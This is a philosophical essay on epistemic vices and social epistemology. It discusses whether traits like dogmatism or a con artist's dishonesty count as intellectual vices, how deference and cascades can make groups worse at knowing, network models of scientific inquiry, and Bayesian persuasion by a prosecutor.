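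Cassam and Driver disagree about whether dogmatism is a vice in someone whose beliefs are mostly true. By Driver's test it isn't, because the beliefs are true. Cassam thinks it is, because a person who holds a belief dogmatically isn't justified in holding it and so doesn't know it. Cassam also counts a defect as an epistemic vice only if people can reasonably criticise it, so insomnia isn't one, even though it may make someone forgetful.

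It is harder to say whose knowledge matters. Cassam describes epistemic vices as harming their possessors as knowers, while accepting that they can harm others too. The con artist's dishonesty doesn't seem to harm him as a knower, but an expert's long-windedness doesn't harm the expert either, who already has the knowledge. It harms the listeners, who don't get it. If that is enough to make long-windedness a vice, the con artist's dishonesty should qualify as well, since many of his customers knew that their water was safe until he called. Obstructivists have to count other people's knowledge to explain their own examples, so they have no good reason to exclude the con artist's dishonesty.

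### Does a vice have to obstruct knowledge?

Dolin argues that obstructing knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for having an intellectual vice.

Some people constantly seek out celebrity gossip or sports trivia. Crerar had already used such people against Driver, arguing that trivial truths are easy to collect, so people who collect them may end up with more true beliefs than most. Dolin extends the point to Cassam. Trivia lovers can use good sources and draw sensible conclusions, so they may have a great deal of knowledge. Yet it can be fair to criticise them for absorbing trivia while they neglect their health or relationships, so their appetite for trivia looks like a vice even though it gives them knowledge.

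Cassam could reply that vices obstruct *valuable* knowledge. Dolin accepts that this might work, but an obstructivist would then need an account of which things are worth knowing.

Dolin's other cases involve people who can do nothing to change what they know. Someone waiting for medical results may fume, although fuming won't affect when the results arrive. Someone else may realise that nobody alive can answer their questions about their family's history, and stop caring about the answers. Dolin thinks that both may deserve criticism, although neither the impatience nor the lack of wonder obstructs knowledge.

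Cassam has a fairly good reply to this. A vice has to obstruct knowledge systematically, but it doesn't have to do so on every occasion. Impatient people often give up on slow inquiries, and the person fuming in the waiting room has the same trait. Dolin would probably say that this misses what is wrong, because we dislike the person's attitude itself, not what it might do somewhere else. The two sides seem to have different intuitions here, and the example doesn't show which is right.

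Dolin disputes the claim that obstructing knowledge is sufficient to make a trait an epistemic vice by describing people who are trying to become better thinkers and haven't yet succeeded. Some grew up with domineering know-it-alls and are determined not to be like them. Any feeling of confidence reminds them of their parents or their priest, so they abandon beliefs too easily and are slow to form new ones. Others grew up in places where people frowned on independent thought. They now think for themselves, but badly, because they haven't learned how to gather or weigh evidence. Both traits systematically obstruct knowledge, but Dolin thinks it would be wrong to blame or criticise these people, who mainly need gentle guidance.

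The strength of this objection depends on how harsh a word "vice" is. Cassam allows that some vices are only mildly reprehensible and that people can be open to criticism for traits they couldn't help acquiring. A teacher who tells a timid student that she gives up on good ideas too quickly is criticising her, however kindly. The trivia case seems more troublesome for Cassam, because in that case the person really does gain a lot of knowledge.

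### Knowing something because of a vice

Trivia lovers know things because they use good sources, and their self-indulgence only affects which things they know. Paulson (2024), in *Epistemically Vicious Knowledge*, argues for the stronger claim that a person can know something *because* their inquiry was vicious.

The main example, adapted from one by Hilary Kornblith, is a smug young physicist. Her theory about the value of the gravitational constant is true and well supported by her evidence. Her colleagues try to tell her about evidence against it, which is misleading, though nobody in the story has any reason to think so. She is too absorbed in admiring herself to take in what they say. If she had listened, she would have had a good reason to doubt her theory, and she would have either given it up or gone on believing it irrationally. Either way, she would not have known that it was true,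 so she owes her knowledge partly to her smugness.

Paulson gets to this conclusion in stages:

1. People can be lucky to have the evidence they have and still know something. If a bank robber's mask slips for a second while you happen to be looking, and you recognise Jesse James, you know who robbed the bank.
2. They can also be lucky to *lack* misleading evidence. Suppose you see Tom Grabit steal a library book. His mother is telling everyone that Tom's identical twin is in town, which is a lie, and if you had left home five minutes earlier you would have met her and believed her. You didn't meet her, so you know that Tom took the book.
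3. A vice can be the cause of this luck. Paulson compares a drunk driver who throws a beer can at a cyclist for fun. The throw makes him jerk the steering wheel, and the car swerves and misses a pedestrian he never saw. His vice explains why he didn't hit anyone, but it is still true that he didn't.

The last stage is the most doubtful, because the physicist should have listened, and some would say that evidence a person ought to have can count against their belief just as much as evidence they do have. Paulson agrees that the physicist should, in some sense, have had the evidence, but denies that failing to take it in makes her irrational. This verdict is at least plausible, since people often know things they should have looked into more carefully.

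If this is right, it is a problem for Sosa and Greco, who explain knowledge as a success that someone deserves credit for because it comes from their ability. The physicist's success depends on her smugness as well as her physics, and it isn't obvious why the smugness shouldn't cancel the credit for the physics. They could reply that her true belief shows only her ability in physics, and that her smugness just kept a distraction away, as a wall might shelter an archer from the wind. Paulson answers that her success depends on both, so we still need a reason to give her full credit.

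Cassam can accept the smugness example more easily than the con artist example, because smugness still gets in the way of knowledge most of the time. The con artist's way of dealing with people routinely gives him knowledge, and not by luck.

### What the con artist wants

Perhaps his motives make him vicious. Epistemic malevolence seems to describe them well. On Jason Baehr's account, epistemically malevolent people treat knowledge, or some other epistemic good, as an enemy, and they can have practical reasons for doing so. One of Baehr's examples is Descartes's imagined demon, who deceives people about everything. Matthews (2025), in *Vice, Skill, and the Non-Ideal*, notes that Baehr leaves open whether epistemic malevolence is always an epistemic vice.

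Many con artists are probably not malevolent in this sense. The filter seller lies for money, and he would happily sell to a householder who knew the filter was useless. Keith Raymond Harris would call this dishonesty without malevolence. But the distinction is slight, because the con artist does regularly work against his customers' knowledge, and Baehr allows that a malevolent person may do so for the sake of something else.

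Crerar distinguishes two versions of the view that bad motives make a vice. On the first, a vicious person must have a bad epistemic motive, such as wanting whatever beliefs are most comfortable. This leaves out people like the hero of Ivan Goncharov's novel *Oblomov*, who is so lazy that when he tries to think he can't decide what to think about first. He has no epistemic aims, so he has no bad ones. On the second version, a vicious person need only lack a good motive that they ought to have.

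The con artist could be vicious on either version, as long as motives concerning other people's beliefs count. His motive concerning his own beliefs is excellent, since he badly wants to be right about his customers, but he wants them to be wrong about their water. Saying that he only wanted this for the money doesn't help him much. Crerar argues that wanting something epistemically bad reflects badly on a person, even if they want it as a means to something else. Crerar's example is someone who wants to hold beliefs that protect her own privileges, but the point seems just as good when the beliefs are someone else's.

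Both versions have difficulty explaining vicious people who do want the truth. Crerar borrows one example from Robert Roberts and Jay Wood, who describe Galileo as so sure of his own superiority that he disregarded other scientists' work and overestimated the strength of his own arguments. Another example is Dave, an invented politician who grew up rich, went to the best schools, and thinks that only highly educated people who argue dispassionately are worth listening to. When deciding on a policy that would hurt a marginalised group, he discounts what its members say and trusts advisers who play down the harm. Dave may sincerely want to know what the policy will do, but he consults the wrong people because he thinks they are the ones who know.

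Dave's failure to ask around doesn't show that he cared little about the truth, because someone who is certain that he already knows whom to ask can want the truth a great deal. Crerar also points out that it takes less to deserve blame than to deserve praise. A person who absent-mindedly takes change from a collection box may well deserve blame, though nobody deserves praise for giving to charity by mistake. So bad motives seem sufficient for a vice but not necessary.

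### Vices that face outwards

We can clear the con artist of epistemic vice only if we consider his beliefs alone, and Harris argues that we should also consider other people's. Reliabilists value an ability because it produces true beliefs or knowledge, and that reason doesn't require the beliefs to belong to the ability's owner. Their theory resembles consequentialism in ethics, which usually counts a benefit equally whoever receives it, so it would be odd for them to count only the owner's beliefs.

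Responsibilists value a love of truth and knowledge. A scientist who works mainly so that future generations will understand something seems to have this love to an unusual degree, even if she never learns the answer herself. Moral vices, like moral virtues, can be self-regarding or other-regarding. Gluttony mostly harms the glutton, while callousness mostly harms other people.

Harris therefore recognises outward-facing epistemic vices, which don't require a particular victim. Someone who anonymously posts false stories online, hoping to cause general confusion, very likely has such a vice.

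The reliabilist vice that Harris describes, however, is a *lack* of testimonial effectiveness, and the con artist's testimony is effective. If he told people that their water was safe, most of them would believe that too. On this classification, his fault is one of motive. He has the vice of dishonesty, which for Harris means that he isn't properly concerned about how his words affect other people's beliefs.

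Harris's argument seems to allow for another reliabilist vice, a stable disposition that reliably leaves other people with false beliefs. This effects-vice sounds like a good description of the con artist, but his charm and skill at reading people would help him sell a working filter just as well as a useless one. They reliably produce false beliefs only when he uses them to lie, and he lies because of what he wants. Even if we start from the effects, we need his motives to explain why his skill does so much damage, so Harris seems to have classified him correctly.

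### Getting better at it

Connecting a vice with a skill may still seem strange, because having an intellectual vice usually sounds like being bad at something. Linda Zagzebski has written that vices leave people with "anti-skills". Lani Watson, who studies the practice of asking questions, associates intellectual virtues with good questioning and vices with bad questioning. Annas (2023), writing about virtue and vice more generally, says that if vice doesn't have the structure of a skill, we need some other way to understand the intelligence that vicious people often show.

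Matthews blames what Crerar calls the *inversion thesis*, the assumption that for every feature of virtue, vice either lacks it or has its opposite. Virtues involve skills, such as noticing important details or seeing a question from someone else's point of view. If the thesis is true, vices must involve a lack of skill. The argument is valid, but Matthews sees no reason to accept the thesis without looking at actual vices.

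Matthews's main example is Samantha, an intern at a company where she has always dreamed of working. Her boss tells her to hide evidence of the company's malpractice. She refuses, but gives in when he reminds her how easily he could replace her. She is reluctant at first, but she gets better at hiding evidence, her colleagues praise her, and her boss eventually offers her a job. Matthews calls her ability a vice-indexed skill, meaning a skill associated with an epistemic vice, in this case intellectual dishonesty or perhaps epistemic malevolence.

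People can have the vice without the skill. Another intern might be just as willing to hide the evidence but be bad at it, repeatedly leaving copies in the printer. The skill can also develop without pressure from a corrupt workplace. In a variation on the story, the boss, Samuel, becomes good at hiding evidence, which he does because he wants to keep people from the truth.

Drawing on Matt Stichter's work on skill, Matthews argues that people who develop such a skill do worse epistemically than people who don't. Becoming skilled takes practice, and people keep practising only if they care enough about the result. Samantha wanted the job so much that she gradually stopped caring about the evidence, while Samuel was hostile to it from the start. Matthews compares two torturers who extract the same information, one through skill and the other by luck. Both have done something terrible, but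 there is something worse about having taken the time to learn how.

This argument gives good reason to think that skill is *evidence* of bad motives, but less reason to think that the skill itself makes the vice worse. A natural liar who had never needed to practise would have the skill without the dedication, and it isn't obvious that he would be more vicious than someone who worked hard at lying and never got any good at it. The natural liar would deceive more people, but that is a difference in effects, and Matthews's argument is mostly about motives.

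Samantha's growing skill helps to make her dishonest, but a vice can also come first. Cassam describes "epistemic insouciance", which is roughly indifference to whether what one says is true, and connects it with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. People who don't care whether their claims are true still have to work out what it suits them to say. Frankfurt saw some tension in the idea of carefully made bullshit, because taking care means accepting standards, but he acknowledged that some bullshitters use market research, opinion polls and psychological tests to get every word right. Matthews suspects that in practice the vice and the skill usually reinforce each other. The con artist, for example, may learn something about lying from each sale and also come to see lying as more normal.

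Vice-indexed skills also bear on whether vices obstruct knowledge. Philosophers distinguish knowing *that* something is so from knowing *how* to do something. Matthews (2026), in *Knowing How to be Vicious*, argues that people can gain know-how by acquiring or exercising certain vices, and that both main kinds of theory need to account for this. If so, some vices routinely give their owners knowledge. The con artist, for example, knows how to calm a suspicious householder. An obstructivist then has to explain why the knowledge a vice blocks matters more than the knowledge it brings. Part of the answer is that other people's knowledge counts too, and thirty households have lost knowledge they could use, while what the con artist has learned is of little use to anyone but him.

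### Is this just a moral failing?

Someone might accept all this and still deny that the con artist has an *epistemic* vice. The con artist steals by lying. Dishonesty is a moral vice, and it isn't clear what we add by calling it an epistemic one as well.

This objection gets some support from the individualistic way philosophers have usually thought about intellectual virtue. They have assumed that only individual people, not groups, have virtues (*subject individualism*), that people who succeed through virtue do so by themselves (*trait individualism*), and that a person's intellectual virtues are good for that person (*value individualism*). The objection relies on value individualism. Zagzebski comes close to stating it when she says that people who are motivated to know primarily want to have something for themselves, and only indirectly for others. If intellectual virtues benefit their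 owner, it is natural to think that intellectual vices harm their owner, and the con artist's capacity does not harm the con artist.

Reliabilists can give up value individualism without changing much else in their view, since they can say that any ability is valuable if it helps anyone acquire, keep or pass on knowledge.

The question is harder for responsibilists who follow Aristotle, because they think virtues are valuable for helping their owner flourish, or live a good human life. They could reply that people learn most of what they know from others, so those who help their neighbours know more will usually become better informed themselves. That is true of most people, but the reply is weak against the con artist, who profits from his customers' ignorance and gets his information from his own observations and from test results that other people published honestly.

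So these responsibilists need a stronger claim. They might say that human beings are by nature members of a community of knowers, and that contributing to it is part of living well whether or not it brings them other benefits. Jason Kawall suggests something like this when he treats being an honest and clear source of information as part of a person's own epistemic flourishing. Heidi Grasswick argues that inquiry is a kind of dialogue that requires people to respond to other knowers. On either view, the con artist fails as a knower even while he learns, because he treats other people's beliefs only as things to exploit. A responsibilist who finds these views too demanding will probably say that the con artist's failing is purely moral.

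Another reason to distinguish the two kinds of vice is that either can occur without the other. A long-winded expert may be doing nothing immoral. Matthews mentions people who hide evidence to disrupt an oppressive regime. They may be doing something admirable, even though they are keeping the truth from someone, and in that case it is unclear whether their skill expresses an intellectual vice.

However, a trait isn't an epistemic vice just because it damages knowledge. A man who burns down a library to collect the insurance may destroy much knowledge, but nobody would call arson an epistemic vice. His plan would have worked just as well with a warehouse, whereas a con artist's plan works only if people end up with false beliefs. That seems a good enough reason to call the con artist's vice epistemic as well as moral.

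### Four cases

We can compare the theories by applying them to four people in the same town. The first is the con artist. The second is a sincere propagandist who has convinced herself, on weak evidence, that the water is contaminated, and who campaigns very skilfully against it. The third is an honest engineer, like the mumbling one described earlier, who knows the water is safe but convinces hardly anyone. The fourth is a careless sharer who forwards alarming posts about the reservoir to two hundred neighbours without reading past the headlines.

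| Case | Judged by effects on the owner's knowledge | Judged by effects on anyone's knowledge | Judged by motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Con artist | No vice | Vice | Vice, if motives about other people's beliefs count |
| Sincere propagandist | Vice, if she often forms beliefs this way | Vice, if she often forms and spreads beliefs this way | No vice, if she really wants the truth for herself and others |
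| Honest but unconvincing expert | No vice | Vice, if we can fairly criticise him for it | No vice |
| Careless sharer | Depends on whether she believes what she shares | Vice, if what she shares often misleads people | Vice, if she knows the risk and doesn't care |

The propagandist is the hardest case for those who judge by motives alone. Like Dave, she wants the truth but seeks it badly, and she wants her neighbours to have it too. Crerar would say that she is vicious if her bad judgement is an entrenched pattern. Her persuasiveness doesn't make her vicious, since a less persuasive person could have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence, but it does determine how many of her neighbours share her mistake. If she comes to suspect that her evidence is weak and carries on regardless, she will also be open to criticism under the theories based on motives.

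People who judge vices by their effects have more trouble with the engineer. He knows the truth and wants others to know it, so "vice" sounds much too strong. Yet Harris counts this kind of failure as a vice, and Cassam says the same about obscurity and long-windedness. Crerar regards defects of this reliabilist kind as real but less serious than defects of character, which seems right for the engineer, who needs some help with public speaking.

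Harris calls the sharer's vice communicative recklessness, which means communicating without proper regard for the likely effects on other people's beliefs. A reckless person need not intend to deceive anyone or believe anything false. Harris describes a social media user who wants more followers, searches extremist forums for the most shocking posts, and reposts them with sincere condemnations. Some readers will find the posts persuasive anyway, and a user who realises this but is unmoved by it is reckless.

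People can affect what others believe online without saying or sharing anything, because platforms use clicks and viewing habits to decide what to recommend. Harris thinks that people who know this and still watch misleading videos for fun, without caring at all about the effect on others, are reckless too, though he allows that the platforms may deserve more of the blame. A viewer who doesn't know that their viewing affects recommendations need not have a vice, although others may see just as many misleading videos as a result.

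## How can traits that help each person know make a group worse at knowing?

The con artist and the careless sharer leave their town knowing less because they have bad aims or handle evidence badly. But a town can also end up knowing less when its people have no such faults. They may be open-minded and trust the right experts, and each may know more as a result. Philosophers came to this idea from the opposite one, that people's intellectual faults can sometimes help their groups.

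### Individual vices that help a group

In *The Fable of the Bees* (1714), the Anglo-Dutch philosopher Bernard Mandeville argued that private vices such as greed and vanity can benefit the public. In *Mandevillian Intelligence*, Smart applies this idea to thinking. A group has mandevillian intelligence when traits we normally count as vices in its members, such as forgetfulness, bias or dogmatism, help the group think well.

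Smart treats a group's inquiry as a search. Scientists looking for the best theory have a huge number of possibilities to explore, and if they all move to the best one found so far, nobody explores the others. A dogmatic scientist who refuses to move will often be wrong, but if the others have settled too early, it helps that someone is still working on an alternative.

Smart concludes that whether a trait is a vice can depend on whether we are assessing a person or a group. But Smart accepts that the same vices can also ruin a group, and that a group will often need some members who have the vice and others who don't, so the conclusion doesn't mean that groups should recruit dogmatists.

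### Knowledge that depends on copying

In *Knowledge From Vice*, Levy and Alfano argue that some of the most important human knowledge routinely depends on dispositions that look like vices.

They mean cumulative culture, the knowledge that each generation inherits and adds to, such as how to make traditional Inuit winter clothing. People had to take caribou skins at the right time of year, then stretch, scrape and moisten them repeatedly, and the footwear alone had five layers. No individual could have worked all this out. In the 1820s an epidemic seems to have killed many older members of one group, the Polar Inuit, and the survivors lost the designs for kayaks and snow houses. They didn't recover these designs until another group arrived around 1862.

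Thinking for yourself can be dangerous when the reason for a practice is hard to see. Cassava, a staple food in parts of South America, contains enough poison to cause chronic illness. The Tukanoans scrape, grate and wash the roots, boil the liquid, and leave the rest for two days before baking it. The poison affects only some people, and only after they have relied on cassava for a long time, so a curious cook who skipped a step would probably notice nothing wrong. When traders took cassava to West Africa in the seventeenth century, they didn't take the method with it, and cyanide poisoning is still a problem in some areas.

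Levy and Alfano think that people preserve such methods through a deference close to servility. In one experiment, adults showed children and chimpanzees how to pull in sweets with a rake, but held it so that many sweets slipped between the prongs. The chimpanzees turned the rake over and did better, while the children tended to copy the adults. Teachers may also have to be dogmatic, and may pass on false reasons along with a useful practice. In Fiji, pregnant women avoid certain fish because people say the baby will resemble the fish, but the custom probably prevents miscarriages.

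Levy and Alfano argue that the filters people use to choose whom to copy are too crude to deserve much credit, although being choosy sounds more like a competence than a vice. People prefer to copy those who are successful or have been reliable before. But people who admire a basketball star will also copy the star's choice of watch, and hearing one person repeat a claim several times can make it as convincing as hearing it from several people.

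Even so, Levy and Alfano don't want to call these dispositions virtues. Servile copying may have good effects, but it doesn't express a love of knowledge, and people already do so much of it that nobody needs to encourage it. A reliabilist might be more willing to call it a virtue, because it is stable and often works in a culture that has tested its practices over centuries. But the Fijian case makes even this doubtful, since copying there reliably produces safe pregnancies, but the accompanying belief is false.

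### Individual virtues that harm a group

Astola, Bland and Alfano argue in *Some Virtues Become Vices When Too Many People Possess Them* that virtues can harm a group. They call a trait a mandevillian vice if it is good or admirable in an individual but systematically bad for the group.

Their explanation is that groups need people with different dispositions, and virtue makes people more alike. Aristotle thought courage lies between cowardice and recklessness. Because there are many ways to miss the middle and only one way to hit it, a town of courageous people has less variety than a town of people who are cowardly or reckless to different degrees. Intellectual virtues reduce variety in the same way.

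One of their examples is apt deference, or relying on others when they are more likely to be right than you are. At a livestock show, about eight hundred people guessed the weight of an ox. The scientist Francis Galton found that their guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, one pound less than the true weight. Nearly everyone there would have done better to adopt the average than to keep their own guess. But if they had all tried to copy each other from the start, the average would not have been worth adopting.

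The following numbers are an illustration. Suppose that 101 townspeople have to vote on whether their water is safe. Each has looked into it a little and is right 60 per cent of the time on questions like this, and their mistakes are independent of one another. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the chance of that is:

Σ C(101, *k*) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.98, adding up the terms from *k* = 51 to *k* = 101

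Now an engineer from outside the town gives a talk. She is right 70 per cent of the time, her mistakes are independent of theirs, and she is very convincing. Anyone who adopts her view goes from being right 60 per cent of the time to 70 per cent. But if all 101 people adopt it, the majority is right only when she is.

| People who follow the engineer | How often the average voter is right | How often the majority is right |
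|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 98% |
| 10 | 61% | 94% |
| 20 | 62% | 80% |
| 30 | 63% | 71% |
| 101 | 70% | 70% |

As the engineer persuades more people, the average voter becomes more likely to be right, but the majority becomes less likely to be. If the engineer has 20 followers and is wrong, all 20 vote wrong. The majority can then be right only if at least 51 of the other 81 people are right, and we would expect only about 49 to be.

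The engineer has done the town some good if all that matters is what people privately believe. But if the town will act on the vote, she has made it much more likely to act on a mistake, even though she is honest, better informed than her listeners and high in testimonial effectiveness.

The best way to combine independent yes-or-no judgements like these is to weight each one by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which gives about 0.85 for the engineer (ln(0.7/0.3)) and about 0.41 for each voter (ln(0.6/0.4)). So her opinion should count for about two votes, but once she has persuaded 20 people, she in effect has 20. Models of larger networks give a similar result. According to Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, groups do best when people's connections match their reliability, and experiments have found that a group's estimates drift towards the first guesses of its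 best-connected members.

The same thing can happen without anyone especially persuasive. Zollman describes a game in which people take turns to draw three marbles from a bag and announce whether they think it contains more red or more blue. They hear earlier announcements but don't see anyone else's marbles. Suppose you are fourth, you draw two blues and a red, and the first three people all said "red". The first person must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels out your evidence. The second announcement makes red slightly more likely, and the third adds almost nothing, since that person would probably have said "red" anyway. So you reasonably say "red", and nobody after you learns about your two blue marbles. Everyone behind you reasons the same way. A group of perfectly rational people can therefore get stuck on the wrong answer, even if all their marbles together pointed to the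 right one.

The other main example is open-mindedness. People with myside bias readily accept arguments for their own view and look hard for faults in arguments against it. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that this can be useful when people who disagree discuss an issue, because every view then has a keen defender and a keen critic. Astola and colleagues suggest that two people with opposite biases and an unbiased mediator will often explore more arguments than they otherwise would. A court works similarly. If both lawyers were as even-handed as the judge, they might not search hard enough for weaknesses in each other's cases. But if people are too biased to change their minds at all, the group splits.

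### Is diversity really what helps?

It is less clear that a mix of dispositions explains these benefits. In simulations by Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor, a group whose members all had the same moderate myside bias still reached more accurate agreement than an unbiased group. A defender of the mechanism can reply that real discussions often give people different roles, as a court does. But in the voting example, the majority would still be right 98 per cent of the time even if all 101 people had identical temperaments, as long as they judged independently.

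Variety of character may also matter because it keeps some people judging for themselves. In a model by Benoît de Courson and colleagues, agents could either gather information themselves, which took effort, or follow others. When they cared almost entirely about being accurate, they all ended up following, so nobody brought in new information. When they also benefited moderately from having followers, a minority kept gathering information. When popularity mattered too much, the information gatherers disappeared again. If real communities resemble this model, some desire for an audience may help the group know more.

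The account of mandevillian vices also takes inspiration from a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page. They consider a problem that no single person can always solve, and a pool of people in which, wherever one gets stuck, someone else can make progress. They prove that a randomly chosen group can then outperform a group of the best individual performers, because in a large enough pool the "best" group consists of copies of the single best performer, who all get stuck in the same places. In a large enough random group, whenever one person gets stuck, someone else can make progress.

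In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that Hong and Page's theorem, as stated, needed a further assumption, and that with it the theorem was close to trivial, because the conclusion followed almost directly from what they had assumed. Her objection seems a good reason not to treat the theorem as evidence about real committees, whose best members are not copies of each other. It matters less to the case against apt deference, since neither the voting example nor the marble game uses the theorem.

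### The independence thesis

In *The Independence Thesis* (2011), Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks defended the more general claim that rational individuals can form irrational groups and rational groups can have irrational members. They proved that whether this is true depends on what "rational" means.

In their model, scientists repeatedly choose which of several theories to test, and see their own and their neighbours' results. A method is successful if the chance that its user is working on the best theory approaches 1 as inquiry goes on.

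Suppose a scientist usually tests whichever theory has done best so far, but at stage *n* picks one at random with a probability of about 1/*n*. Her random tests become rarer but never stop, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If she works alone, she will eventually settle on the best theory.

Now suppose that she does fewer random tests when other people give her more evidence. With two colleagues who share everything, she might reduce her rate to 1/*n*³. Because 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … never gets much above 1.2, she can expect to do only one or two random tests in her whole career. If her colleagues use the same method, all three may settle on a poor theory and never leave it, even though the method works for each of them alone.

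Traits that make each person worse at knowing can also make a group better at it. Imagine scientists who each have a favourite theory. They test their favourite with probability 1/*n* and otherwise test whichever theory is doing best. Any one of them working alone could miss the best theory, because she only tests her favourite and the current leader. But if every theory is somebody's favourite, someone will keep testing the best one, and news of its success will gradually spread through the network.

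However, some methods lead their users to the best theory whatever the people around them do. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues prove that if everyone uses a method of this kind, the group succeeds too. So rational individuals can form an irrational group if "rational" means using a method that works for someone investigating alone, but not if it means using one that works whatever others do.

These results concern inquiry that goes on for ever, and they don't tell us how often real groups benefit from irrational members. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, are sceptical about the usual real-world examples, and suggest thinking of cascades like the marble game in terms of cooperation. In experiments, some players announce the guess their own marbles support and ignore what they have heard. This helps everyone who guesses after them, and they may be doing it for that reason,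 even though it can look irrational.

### Two drugs and too much news

Zollman's best-known model, from 2007, shows how sharing honest results can lead a group to the wrong answer. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) illustrates the model with doctors choosing between two drugs. The doctors all know that drug A works for 50 per cent of patients. Drug B works for 50.1 per cent, but they know only that the figure is either 50.1 or 49.9.

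1. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better.
2. Doctors who are more than 50 per cent confident in B give it to 1,000 patients. The others prescribe A.
3. Each doctor sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with, and updates her confidence by Bayes's theorem.
4. They repeat this until they are all prescribing A or are all nearly certain that B is better.

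Prescribing A produces no evidence about B, so if every doctor switches to A, they will never discover their mistake.

This can happen with only a little bad luck. If B really works for 50.1 per cent of patients, a batch of 1,000 will contain 480 successes or fewer about one time in ten. A result of 480 multiplies a doctor's odds that B is better by (0.501/0.499)⁻⁴⁰, or about 0.85. A doctor who was 53 per cent confident in B drops to 49 per cent and goes back to A. This one result would be enough to send any doctor whose confidence was between 50 and 54 per cent back to A.

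If all the doctors are in touch with each other, everyone sees the unlucky batch at once. If they are arranged in a ring and hear only from the colleagues on either side, only three see it, so the others are more likely to keep testing B. Zollman found that fully connected groups agreed sooner but were more likely to agree on the worse drug.

Zollman later used the history of stomach ulcers as a real example. In 1954 a prominent specialist, Eddy Palmer, examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, partly because he used a stain that didn't show them well. Most researchers came to think that bacteria had nothing to do with ulcers, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed otherwise. Zollman thinks Palmer's careful study convinced too many people too quickly. But others have since argued that researchers had already given up on bacteria before Palmer published. If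 so, this isn't an example of too much communication.

Rosenstock and colleagues also tested how widely the effect holds by running the model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients a round, the ring's advantage was under 2 percentage points if B worked for 51 per cent of patients, and it disappeared at 52.5 per cent. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1 per cent, fully connected groups found the better drug 99.12 per cent of the time. Rings always found it, but they took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected groups.

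Hearing less helps only when the problem is hard, meaning the options are nearly equal, the group is small or each batch of evidence is small. Rosenstock and colleagues never found the effect reversed in this model, but over most of the range they tested, they found no measurable benefit to offset the delay. They don't think we know which settings resemble real science, so we should be less confident that the effect is common in real science.

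This seems right, and it makes the model a poor argument for withholding information from scientists. The model is still good evidence that a group can go wrong even when all its members report honestly and reason well, without the selective reporting that later models add. There is also experimental support for the benefit of variety on hard problems. In several experiments that Zollman reviews, groups searching for good solutions sometimes did better when their members saw less of each other's work.

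Rosenstock and colleagues suggest other ways to avoid settling too early, such as having some scientists keep exploring both options or requiring more data before anyone draws a conclusion. But Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that whatever keeps scientists' opinions varied can also delay their agreement on a theory that works. Zollman found that agents who start with extreme beliefs and hear little from each other may never agree on the truth.

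### Too much of a virtue?

When Astola and colleagues presented their view online, Timothy Sommers objected that always deferring to others is not a virtue. He argued that any theory of virtue already accounts for excess, so if a town has too much deference or mercy, its people aren't being deferential or merciful in a virtuous way. He also thought that serious trouble would arise only if everybody deferred every time, and that the examples looked more like a collective action problem, in which individually sensible choices add up to a bad result.

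The point about everybody deferring every time seems wrong. In the voting example, the majority's accuracy falls from 98 to 80 per cent when only 20 people out of 101 follow the engineer. Each of the 20 is deferring to someone more reliable, so it is hard to say that they are deferring too much. A pseudonymous reply defending the essay gives an everyday case. If you don't know where a concert is, it makes sense to follow people who seem to be on their way there, but they may all be following each other.

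Sommers could say that a truly virtuous person would defer less when too many others are deferring. The pseudonymous reply accepts that a perfect person might do this, but argues that it is a lot to ask, because you would have to know how your neighbours were forming their beliefs and readjust your character whenever you joined a new group. Alfano adds that people's traits are hard to change, so it may be more useful to think about how to combine people with different faults.

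Sommers seems to be right that this is a collective action problem. Zollman says much the same about cascades, in which listening to others makes each person better informed but the group worse informed. This doesn't refute Astola and colleagues, because a trait can cause a collective action problem. But "vice" may be the wrong word for apt deference, which is at most an effects-vice, and only in some groups. Apt deference also seems to fail Cassam's test that a vice must be open to reasonable criticism, since it would be hard to criticise a voter for believing an engineer who knows more than she does.

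The town could more easily change how it votes. If people wrote down their own judgements before the engineer spoke, the majority would be right 98 per cent of the time, and everyone could then adopt its answer and be right just as often. But this works only if people have already investigated the water themselves, and someone who expects to hear the answer from an engineer, or from the other hundred voters, has little reason to do so.

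## How can persuasion using only true statements leave an audience no better informed?

The engineer who swung the town's vote misled people only when she was mistaken herself. But a persuader who knows exactly what he is doing can say only true things to a listener who reasons perfectly and get his way far more often, without improving the listener's decisions at all.

### The prosecutor and the judge

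*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a judge who must convict or acquit a defendant. She thinks convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one are equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 per cent. She and the prosecutor both initially put that probability at 30 per cent. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

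The law makes him report everything his investigation finds, so he can't lie or hide evidence. But he does choose the investigation, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. His best choice is one that always flags a guilty defendant and also flags three-sevenths of innocent ones. When the judge hears that the investigation has flagged someone, she works out the probability of guilt:

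(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

This is just enough for her to convict. (At exactly 50 per cent she doesn't mind either way, and the model assumes that she convicts. If she didn't, the prosecutor could flag very slightly fewer innocent people.) Out of 100 such defendants, the results would be:

| Investigation | Convicted | Guilty but acquitted | Innocent but convicted | Right verdicts |
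|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Fully informative | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The judge knows that 70 per cent of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She still convicts 60 per cent of them, and her verdicts are correct exactly as often as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing the evidence.

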